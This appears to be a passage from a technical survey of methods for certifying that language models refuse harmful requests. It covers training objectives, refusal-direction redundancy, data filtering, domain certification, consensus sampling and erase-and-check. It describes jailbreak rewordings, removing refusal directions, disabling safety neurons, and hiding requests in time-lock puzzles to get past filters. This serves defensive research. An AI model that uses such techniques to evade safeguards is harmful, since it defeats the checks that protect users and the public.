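The integral adds up the improvements and ignores deterioration. Suppose every answer from the reference model has a cost of 1, while the tuned model's answers have a cost of 0 in 99% of cases and 10 in the rest. The integral is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1 that is possible when costs can't be negative, even though the worst 1% of answers now have ten times the cost. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a positive value does not guarantee that the tuned model is better at every quantile.

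Even if the tuned model were better at every quantile, it could still fail on a particular prompt, because the method pools the costs from all prompts before comparing them. Suppose the reference model answers every prompt harmfully 1% of the time, while the tuned model always answers one prompt in a thousand harmfully and never does so for the rest. The tuned model's costs are stochastically smaller, since only 0.1% of its answers are harmful. But anyone who knows one of the prompts it fails on can get a harmful answer every time, up from 1% of the time with the reference model.

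The method can also give more weight to the worst answers, for example by limiting the average harm score of the worst 0.1%. If a harmful answer scores 1, a wording that appears in one prompt in 100,000 and always gets a harmful answer adds only 0.01 to that average. Averaging over a smaller share of answers would catch rarer wordings but need more samples. Chittepu and colleagues report that their models were less harmful than those trained with Safe RLHF, including on HarmBench requests from outside the training data, so the approach may well improve typical behaviour.

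### A penalty on every unsafe answer

A penalty that applies to each unsafe answer comes closer to a limit for every prompt. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, subtract a fixed amount $C$ from the reward of any answer labelled unsafe, however helpful it is. Let $\Delta$ be the helpfulness reward of a harmful answer minus that of a refusal. At the optimum,

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{harm})}{\pi^*(\text{refusal})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{harm})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{refusal})} \times e^{\Delta/\beta} \times e^{-C/\beta}.$$

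Suppose that on every prompt the reference model's odds of harm are at most a million to one and $\Delta$ is at most 2. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $C = 10$, the optimum's odds of harm are at most $10^6 \times e^{20} \times e^{-100}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-29}$. As in the earlier example with a large reward gap, the optimum would meet a strict uniform guarantee if the safety labels were correct on every prompt. The probability of harm reaches zero only as $C$ goes to infinity.

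Training with a large $C$ turned out to be numerically unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues edit the data to imitate its effect. If raters preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, they swap the two. If both answers are unsafe, they drop the pair. They then train with a moderate $C$. In one version of their method, which matches an earlier method called SafeDPO, the loss for a safe answer paired with an unsafe one is

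$$-\log \sigma(\beta m - C),$$

where $m$ is again the change in the log-odds of the preferred answer. Ordinary DPO has already lost most of its force at $m = 20$ and $\beta = 0.1$, where the factor that scales each update has fallen to 0.12. With $C = 5$ it is still 0.95, and it doesn't fall to one half until $m$ reaches 50. So the penalty keeps pushing the unsafe answer down for much longer.

Nguyen and colleagues drop pairs in which both answers are unsafe, so the extra push applies only to answers in the remaining pairs. They drop them because the ideal model would give both answers almost no probability, which makes their order irrelevant. But the trained model still has to learn to avoid those answers, and it may most need practice refusing the prompts that drew two unsafe ones. The theorem that their losses recover the ideal solution assumes a model flexible enough to match it. It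 doesn't establish how a network trained on about 27,000 comparisons will respond to a new wording.

### Spreading refusal through the network

None of these objectives determines how the network produces a refusal. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that this is itself a weakness. In engineering, a fail-closed system denies access when one of its parts breaks. But Coalson and Hong confirmed that, in four language models, removing a single direction from the internal activations disables refusal. Six kinds of jailbreak prompt also weakened activity along that direction by up to 83%.

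Their training method builds in backups, one round at a time. Each round begins with a search for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. The method adds this direction to a list and then removes every listed direction from the model's activations on harmful prompts. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the listed directions, an activation $h$ becomes

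$$h - QQ^{\top}h.$$

On harmful prompts, one training method removes the directions the model uses to refuse, at every layer and every token. The model is then trained to refuse without them, so it has to learn another way. On harmless prompts, the method leaves the directions in place and uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

Coalson and Hong used 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones. The harmless set included 200 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, so that the model couldn't succeed by refusing whenever certain words appeared. The original model wrote all the training answers, because a change in style might have interfered with learning the new mechanism.

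Across five models and six attacks, the average attack success rate fell to 1.6%, a reduction of 90% to 97% depending on the model. The models still complied with 88.5% of benign prompts on average, more than with any comparably robust method in the tests. Compliance matters because a defence can look strong simply by refusing too much. Another method cut average attack success on Llama-2-7B from 14.2% to 2.2%, but also cut compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous from 72% to 30%.

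Redundancy works best when the parts fail independently. If a prompt had an independent 10% chance of suppressing each of three mechanisms, it would suppress all three about once in a thousand attempts. But the mechanisms might share a cause of failure. If each becomes active only after the model recognises a request as harmful, a wording that prevents recognition disables them all. Coalson and Hong found that none of the jailbreaks they tested could suppress all the new directions at once, but an attacker could look for one that can.

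Dashtbani and Dmitrienko take a similar approach, disabling safety neurons during preference training. In each of five rounds, they compare the model's activity on matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and mark as safety neurons the 1% in the relevant layers whose activity differs most. During training they disable the most important ones first, and at the end they switch them all back on. The training set has 1,000 safety comparisons and 1,000 harmless examples.

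They then tested the models on 440 harmful requests, each reworded in ten ways. The table gives the average share of requests that succeeded, and the highest share for any of the five rewordings they report in the main text.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Highest after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.6% | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.3% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.1% | 33.0% | 49.1% |
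| Qwen-3-4B | 68.8% | 27.2% | 58.2% |

The averages fell substantially in all four models, and over-refusal hardly changed. After training, each model refused one to four of 100 harmless test prompts. But the last column is more relevant to an attacker, who can choose the rewording. For Qwen, the most effective rewording still worked on more than half the requests.

Some of the benefit probably came from the extra preference training rather than from disabling neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested this on Gemma with an attack that disables safety neurons. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing they were. The attack scored 0.71 on the original model, 0.52 after the same training with no neurons disabled, and 0.23 after the full method. Disabling the neurons all at once instead of gradually gave 0.38, so the gradual schedule also helped. This comparison didn't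 include the reworded requests, so it is unclear how much each part helped there.

Neither method comes with a proof about any set of prompts, and neither is designed to remove the harmful knowledge. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also exclude attackers who train the model further, although anyone who downloads its weights can do this.

### Keeping the knowledge out

A model that never learned how to make a weapon cannot explain how to make one, whatever the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data and then training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

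Their filter first searched for terms from a list that another language model had compiled from papers on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this check without further review. In the fuller version, a small classifier then selected which flagged documents to remove, so that ordinary biology could stay. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the pretraining data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final phase.

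O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark whose questions are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. The unfiltered model scored about 50%, and guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the test could detect a loss of at most about 25 percentage points. Filtering reduced this knowledge about as well as the best methods for suppressing it after training, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The models were small by current standards and had little knowledge of dangerous biology even without filtering, so the experiment doesn't show how completely a filter would keep such knowledge out of a frontier model.

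Filtering withstood further training much better. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted relearning the material. Earlier studies could undo other kinds of safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. A determined attacker could train on more text, since 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model. The experiment therefore shows that restoring the knowledge takes a lot of training, but it doesn't show that more training would fail.

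With unlearning, developers seek the same result by further training a finished model to remove specific knowledge, instead of training a new one from scratch. A related method, circuit breaking, changes the direction of the model's internal activations on harmful examples while preserving its activations on harmless ones. This is meant to disrupt the processing that would lead to a harmful answer.

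Tests by Dashtbani and Dmitrienko suggest that these methods can leave much of the knowledge in place. On Llama-3-8B, circuit breaking cut the success rate of reworded requests from 48% to 16%, slightly better than their own method. But under an attack that disables safety neurons, the model's answers scored 0.79, compared with 0.84 for the unprotected model. On Gemma-2-2B, they tested W-DOOR, which combines refusal training with targeted unlearning. Under a similar attack, answers scored 0.62 with W-DOOR and 0.71 without it, so the content of those answers must have survived. However, the scores don't directly measure correctness, so a model could have lost some accuracy while its answers remained specific and convincing.

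### Ignorance and refusal

For concepts that depend on specialist knowledge, the probability of a correct and usable harmful answer is a product:

$$P(\text{usable answer}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{complies}).$$

Refusal training makes a model less likely to answer a harmful request, while filtering its training data makes any answer it gives less likely to be correct. Suppose a set of instructions depends on ten facts, each with four plausible versions. A model that gets each fact right 90% of the time gets all ten right about 35% of the time. A model that has to guess gets all ten right about once in a million attempts, and an attacker who doesn't know the subject can't tell which attempt was correct.

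Suppose refusal training has cut the chance of compliance with a plain request to one in a million. The knowledgeable model then looks about as safe as the ignorant one. If a jailbreak raises the chance of compliance to nearly 1, the knowledgeable model gives usable instructions a third of the time, but the ignorant one still does so only once in a million attempts, because rewording a request can't by itself supply facts the model lacks.

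A prompt can supply the missing facts, though. If an attacker includes eight of the ten, the ignorant model has to guess only two, and its chance of success rises to about 6%. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking to the filter helped against this. But no defence they tested, alone or in combination, withstood an attacker who trained the model further and also supplied information in the prompt.

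An attacker who already has all the information gains less from the model, but may still benefit if it explains the material or adapts it to new circumstances. A uniform guarantee for the concept has to cover prompts that contain the information, because an attacker could plausibly attach a document to a request. A developer could exclude these prompts and promise only that the model won't reveal anything the prompt doesn't contain. Even this weaker promise would require proof that the model can't infer the missing facts from the ordinary science it has learned, which filtering doesn't provide. The gap may also widen as models become better at reasoning.

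Filtering is also of little use for harmful concepts that need no special knowledge. A model that can write a persuasive letter to a newspaper can write a hundred of them in the names of invented voters. Any filter that removed that ability would make the model much less useful, so safety in these cases has to depend on whether the model is willing to comply.

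## What can be certified by checks around the model?

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put a check between it and the user. The check can withhold a harmful answer no matter how likely the model was to produce it, and its rule can be simple enough to allow proofs. Some checks have bounds that hold for every prompt, whereas the statistical bounds of Nazeri and colleagues hold for one fixed prompt, and constrained training objectives limit an average over prompts. However, these checks also block useful answers.

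### Certified and useless

A worthwhile check has to block harmful answers far more often than useful ones, because blocking almost everything also makes harm unlikely. A model that always apologises is safe but useless. Suppose instead that a system passes on the model's answer with probability $p$ and apologises otherwise. The probability of a harmful answer is then at most $p$ for any prompt. A developer can guarantee a limit of $10^{-9}$ by setting $p = 10^{-9}$, but the system will then answer only about one request in a billion.

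It is easy to guarantee that a narrow service never gives a harmful answer. A bank could have its staff approve 500 answers and let the model only choose among them. If none of the 500 is harmful, no prompt can get a harmful answer, and customers with ordinary questions still get help. The guarantee is harder to make when the model can give answers that nobody has read in advance.

### A guide that never receives the prompt

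Domain certification, the method of Emde and colleagues, replaces the list of approved answers with a second language model. This guide model, $G$, is small and trained from scratch only on text from the permitted subject. It gives each possible answer $y$ a probability $G(y)$ without receiving the prompt, so an attacker's prompt can't change that probability.

The large model $L$ still writes the answers. Their algorithm, called VALID, samples an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens from $L$ and accepts it only if

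$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN,$$

where $k$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. With $k = 2$, for example, $L$ may give the answer up to four times the probability per token that $G$ gives it. If the answer fails the test, VALID samples another, and after $T$ failures it declines to answer.

The threshold grows with $N$ because small differences per token multiply. If $L$ gives each token of an acceptable answer a probability of 0.1 and $G$ gives it 0.05, the ratio of $L$'s probability to $G$'s is 2 for one token but about 1,000 for ten. A fixed threshold would therefore reject good answers merely for being long.

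The bound takes two steps to derive. On any one attempt, either the answer $y$ fails the test for this prompt, and VALID can't return it, or it passes, and then $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$. The chance of sampling and accepting $y$ on one attempt is therefore at most $2^{kN} G(y)$ in both cases. There are at most $T$ attempts, so the complete system $M$ satisfies

$$M(y \mid x) \le T\, 2^{kN} G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

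The right-hand side doesn't contain $x$. This limit is an atomic certificate for the answer $y$, and the largest such limit over the answers in a forbidden set is the domain certificate for that set.

A prompt that makes $L$ very likely to write a forbidden answer also raises the ratio, so the test rejects the answer. An attacker therefore does best with a prompt that keeps the probability of that answer just under the limit.

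If $G$ gives a forbidden 20-token answer an average probability of 0.01 per token, then with $k = 2$ and $T = 1$ no prompt can raise the answer's probability above $(4 \times 0.01)^{20}$, or about $10^{-28}$. This limit shrinks with the answer's length if $2^k$ times $G$'s average probability per token is below 1. If the product is above 1, the limit grows with length and soon becomes uninformative.

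### What the certificates cost

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects: Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. In the medical test, $L$ was Llama-3-8B and $G$ was a 184-million-parameter model trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. The forbidden answers came from a collection of general-knowledge questions with the medical categories removed.

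With $k$ set so that the check rejected 10% of acceptable answers, 95% of the forbidden answers in each of the three tests had a limit below $10^{-10}$. In the medical test, the limit for the median forbidden answer was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability $L$ assigned to it in reply to an ordinary prompt.

The domain certificate is weaker because the least restricted answer in the set determines it. To certify that no forbidden answer in the medical test set could have a probability above $10^{-5}$, the check had to reject 15% of acceptable answers. Emde and colleagues also measured how the check affected Llama's performance on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical questions. They gave credit for a question only if Llama answered it correctly and the check accepted the reference answer written out in full.

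| Limit on each forbidden answer | Certified PubMedQA score | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | – |
| $10^{-5}$ | 66.7% | 9% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 47.7% | 35% |

Their recommended limit of about $10^{-9}$ is much nearer the bottom row than the middle one. At that limit, a medical service would lose many acceptable answers, though it would still answer far more than one request in a billion. A larger $T$ gives the system more attempts, which can recover some of those answers while raising the limit only in proportion to $T$.

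Emde and colleagues tested the guide on its own, which would make the check unnecessary, and found that it performed much worse than the combined system. The guide has little knowledge outside its subject. It is better suited to checking, because it only has to tell permitted text from forbidden text, and a model can do that without being able to answer medical questions well.

### Adding up the limits for one concept

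Refusal of a concept depends on the total probability of its harmful answers, not on the separate limits. For harmful answers of $N$ tokens, adding up the atomic certificates gives

$$\sum_{y \in F_N} M(y \mid x) \le T\, 2^{kN} G(F_N),$$

where $F_N$ is the set of those answers and $G(F_N)$ is their total probability under the guide.

In the medical test, the check separated permitted from forbidden answers best at $k = 5.35$, which corresponds to a factor of about 40 per token in the bound. Suppose a harmful answer has 50 tokens and $G$ gives each token a probability of 0.01. The bound on the probability of any one wording is then $(40 \times 0.01)^{50}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{-20}$. If a writer has on average $c$ interchangeable choices for each token, all with the same probability under $G$, there are $c^{50}$ wordings.

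| Choices per token | Number of wordings | Limit on their total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1.3 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| 1.5 | $6 \times 10^{8}$ | $8 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 2.4 | $1.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.13 |
| 2.5 | $7.9 \times 10^{19}$ | 1 |

The bound in the last row can be reached. Suppose some prompt makes $L$ comply every time, with its probability spread evenly over those $7.9 \times 10^{19}$ wordings. Each wording then has a probability of $1.3 \times 10^{-20}$, which is exactly its limit. Every answer passes the test, so the system gives harmful instructions every time without violating its certificate.

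The sum can sometimes give a useful bound, as the row for 1.5 choices shows. To certify a total of $10^{-9}$ in this example, the guide would have to give all the harmful answers together a probability below about $8 \times 10^{-90}$. Over 50 tokens, this means the words that could continue a harmful answer must together have an average guide probability below about 1.7%. A guide trained on Shakespeare might meet this condition for a modern laboratory protocol, but one trained on chemistry probably wouldn't, because much of any protocol consists of common words and standard phrases that it predicts well.

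The formula simplifies the problem in one respect: $G(F_N)$ is a single number that no prompt can change, so a proof no longer has to account for an attacker's choice of wording. But sampling can't confirm a number that small, because it would take about $4 \times 10^{89}$ harmless samples from the guide. A proof would need a mathematical description of the harmful set, which Emde and colleagues consider out of reach.

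### A harmful concept and its neighbours

The medical test was fairly easy because answers about geography look quite different from answers about drug trials. In the Shakespeare test, the forbidden texts included an old Bible, chosen because its language is close to Shakespeare's. But no test had a forbidden concept inside the permitted subject, such as nerve agents within chemistry.

That case is much harder because legitimate and harmful answers can share most of their words. For example, a pharmacist's assistant might be allowed to say that two drugs are not safe to take together but forbidden to say that they are. Leaving out "not" might change the guide's probability for the sentence by a factor of ten or a hundred. With a factor of 40 per token, the test lets $L$'s probability for a 20-token sentence be up to about $10^{32}$ times the guide's, so a hundredfold difference hardly matters.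 Emde and colleagues concede that their guides may be unable to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. They conclude that VALID can probably keep a model from discussing other subjects but can't align it.

The guide also checks answers without access to the question, but the same answer can be right for one question and wrong for another. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to take a shower. For a dangerous concept, a bare "yes" could confirm an attacker's guess about a procedure, but a guide that rejected every "yes" would ruin the service. Training the large model to repeat the question in its answers would help, but the certificate can't depend on the model doing so.

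For a general assistant, the permitted subject would be nearly everything except the harmful concept, so the guide would have to be a broad model trained on data with the dangerous material filtered out, like the models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. A guide that has learned ordinary chemistry in detail would also assign more probability to dangerous chemistry, so making the guide broad enough for useful answers would weaken the certificate.

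### Requiring several models to agree

A different kind of check limits the total probability of a harmful set directly. Consensus sampling, by Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, uses several models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without assuming which. In each round it picks a model at random, samples an answer and compares the probabilities that all the models give it. It accepts the answer with probability

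$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all the probabilities}}.$$

Suppose two of three models are safe and give a harmful text probabilities of $10^{-30}$ and $2 \times 10^{-30}$, while the third gives it $10^{-10}$. If the third model proposes this text, the system accepts it with probability about $5 \times 10^{-20}$. If the system accepts nothing in $R$ rounds, it declines to answer.

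The chance of returning a given text in one round works out as the average of its $s$ smallest probabilities. This can't exceed its average probability under any fixed group of $s$ models, including the safest group. Adding up over all harmful texts and at most $R$ rounds gives

$$H_{\text{system}} \le R \times (\text{average } H \text{ of the } s \text{ safest models}).$$

The bound applies to any set of answers as a whole, rather than through separate limits that a paraphrase could escape, and nobody needs to describe the set. If two of the three models each give a harmful answer to some prompt with probability $10^{-12}$, and $R$ is 10, the system gives one with probability at most $10^{-11}$, even if the third model always complies.

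However, the limit varies by prompt because it depends on how likely the models themselves are to produce harmful output. The system has a uniform guarantee across prompts only if its safe models already have one. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors, hidden faults planted in one model, than against jailbreaks, which often transfer from one model to another.

The method is more useful when the safe models overlap more, meaning that they give more probability to the same answers. If two safe models have an overlap of 0.2, the chance of declining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$, which falls below 1% at $R = 44$. But overlap shrinks quickly in long answers. If two models shared 90% of their probability at each of 100 tokens, their overlap over the whole answer would be about $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The theorem would then guarantee an answer 63% of the time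 only with about 75,000 rounds, and the limit on harm would rise by the same factor. The method suits short, narrowly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula, where safe models can often agree exactly.

### Certifying the prompt

A check can also examine the prompt before the model answers. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presented an early certificate of this kind, called erase-and-check. It protects against attackers who add tokens to a plain harmful request to confuse a safety filter.

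In the simplest version, the procedure runs the filter on the full prompt, then erases up to $d$ tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. Suppose an attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to the end of a request $P$. One of the versions is then $P$ itself, so if the filter flags $P$, the procedure also blocks the longer prompt. The proof holds for any tokens the attacker adds, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and $d = 20$, it covers about $10^{94}$ endings for each request.

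The procedure therefore certifiably blocks at least the share of harmful prompts that the filter detects in unaltered form. The certificate gives no protection against requests that the filter misses. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters on a benchmark of harmful requests. Llama 2, instructed to act as a classifier, detected 92%, and a small classifier trained for the task detected all 120 of its test prompts. Even with no misses in 120 prompts, the miss rate on similar requests could be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence.

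Kumar and colleagues extended the method to two larger sets of changes, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. For a prompt of 50 tokens and $d = 20$, the approximate numbers are:

| Tokens the attacker may add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,000 |
| Separately, at any positions | $10^{14}$ |

With the small classifier, allowing for six separate tokens already took 28 seconds per prompt. Extra checks also block more harmless prompts, since a single false alarm blocks the prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless version in 1,000, and its errors were independent, 1,000 checks would block 63% of harmless prompts. The trained classifier did much better, letting through about 98% of harmless prompts when the procedure erased blocks of up to 30 tokens, partly because its training data included shortened versions of harmless prompts.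 Llama 2's accuracy fell faster as the number of checks grew.

The erase-and-check certificate covers only queries that contain a recognised harmful request plus a few additions, whereas the attacker described by Su and colleagues may choose any query for the concept. It doesn't cover changes to the request itself, which Kumar and colleagues list as a subject for future work.

### Certificates based on random changes

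Later methods try to allow for changes to existing words through smoothing, which tests many random variants of a prompt and combines the results. SmoothLLM, for example, randomly alters characters. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks declines gradually as more characters change. The paper makes the weaker assumption that an attack has at most a small probability of success after that many changes, and derives a probabilistic guarantee from it. But developers can estimate that probability only for known attacks, so the guarantee doesn't cover a new attack that succeeds more often.

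Randomly deleting tokens can give a guarantee without any assumption about the attack. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and each test keeps a random 20 of them. If an attacker replaces two tokens, the chance that a test includes neither is

$$\frac{80 \times 79}{100 \times 99} \approx 0.64.$$

The attacker can therefore change the outcome of at most 36% of tests. If more than 86% of the tests flagged the original request as harmful, more than half will still flag the altered one. With five replaced tokens, up to 68% of the tests could change, so a majority vote no longer provides a guarantee. Keeping only ten tokens per test would reduce this share to 42%, but the filter would have to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its tokens.

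*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases its certificate on this kind of counting and trains the model to cope with the missing words. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) targets small changes that preserve meaning, such as synonyms, and discards random variants whose meaning has drifted. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences as a general class.

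These certificates cover prompts within a fixed distance of a known request. They suit attacks that add or swap a few tokens, but a new wording for the same concept may differ in every token. Extending the distance to the full length of the prompt would cover all rewordings but also every harmless prompt of the same length, so a filter could satisfy such a certificate only by blocking them all.

### What a weaker filter cannot do

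*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proves that some harmful prompts can get past every filter that is much faster than the model it protects. An earlier version circulated as *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025).

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computation to solve. In the classic version, from 1996, the solution is the remainder when $r^{2^t}$ is divided by $n$, the product of two large primes. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to start with $r$ and square $t$ times in a row, and using more computers doesn't help. The theorem assumes that both time-lock puzzles and one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.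 Cryptographers widely accept both assumptions, though nobody has proved either.

Ball and colleagues show that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. If such a filter lets the harmless prompts through, it must also let through nearly all the harmful ones. The construction hides the harmful request in a puzzle and the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. They extend the result to some filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, provided that there are watermarks (hidden marks in text) that survive the same kinds of edit.

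The theorem proves only that a vulnerable model exists. Ball and colleagues construct a model that checks its prompt for a puzzle, solves it and follows the hidden request. They consider this relevant because a filter supplied by an outside body would have to work for any model, including one whose internals it can't inspect. A developer who knows how its own model works is in a better position. The theorem also doesn't cover filters with about as much computing power as the model, filters that read the model's internal states, or services with so few legitimate prompts that they can list them all.

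Ball and colleagues' result for filters on answers holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The difficulty is in judging the harm, because the proof uses a measure of harm that takes far longer to evaluate than either the model or the filter can run. The consequences of a complicated business plan might be this hard to evaluate. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for a nerve agent are closer to this easy case than to a business plan with hidden effects, at least for a filter with enough knowledge of chemistry. A disguised answer would be harder to catch, but its reader would need to be able to decode it.

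The impossibility result is compatible with domain certification. The harmful answers in Ball and colleagues' proof look like harmless ones and are spread over a vast number of texts, so each can stay below its atomic limit while their total probability is close to 1. Consensus sampling avoids the problem by comparing the probabilities from several models, which is information a filter on answers doesn't have. Kalai and colleagues prove that if $s$ of the models are safe, the unsafe ones can influence each answer by at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits, or four bits when $R$ is 15.

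Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must use at least as much computing power for safety as for capability. This goes further than the theorem, which shows that much weaker filters can't provide a guarantee that covers all models. The theorem doesn't establish how much protection a filter that uses little computing power gives a particular model.

### Filters without a proof

Defenders of ordinary filters can argue that a filter is useful even without a certificate. Kumar and colleagues argue this for faster versions of their own method. One version checks only a random 30% of the shortened prompts, so it loses the guarantee, but it detected more than 90% of the prompts from an automated attack in less than 0.03 seconds each. More recently, Cheng and colleagues reported that their defence cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, while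 the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% was measured on those attacks and is not a certified limit for all prompts.

Even the experiments that Ball and colleagues offer as support for their theorem show some benefit from filtering. They tested two small filters from 2024, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, by sending 1,097 known jailbreak prompts to models that would answer harmful questions when unfiltered. Each filter checked both the prompt and the answer. Depending on the model, 20% to 23% of the attempts got past both checks by Llama Guard 2, and 66% to 71% got past both by ShieldGemma. Some of the answers that passed may have been harmless, so the true failure rates could be lower.

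A filter that stops 80% of attempts slows misuse and gives the operator a chance to notice repeated attempts. But if each new jailbreak had an independent 20% chance of passing, someone who tried ten would have an 89% chance of getting at least one through.
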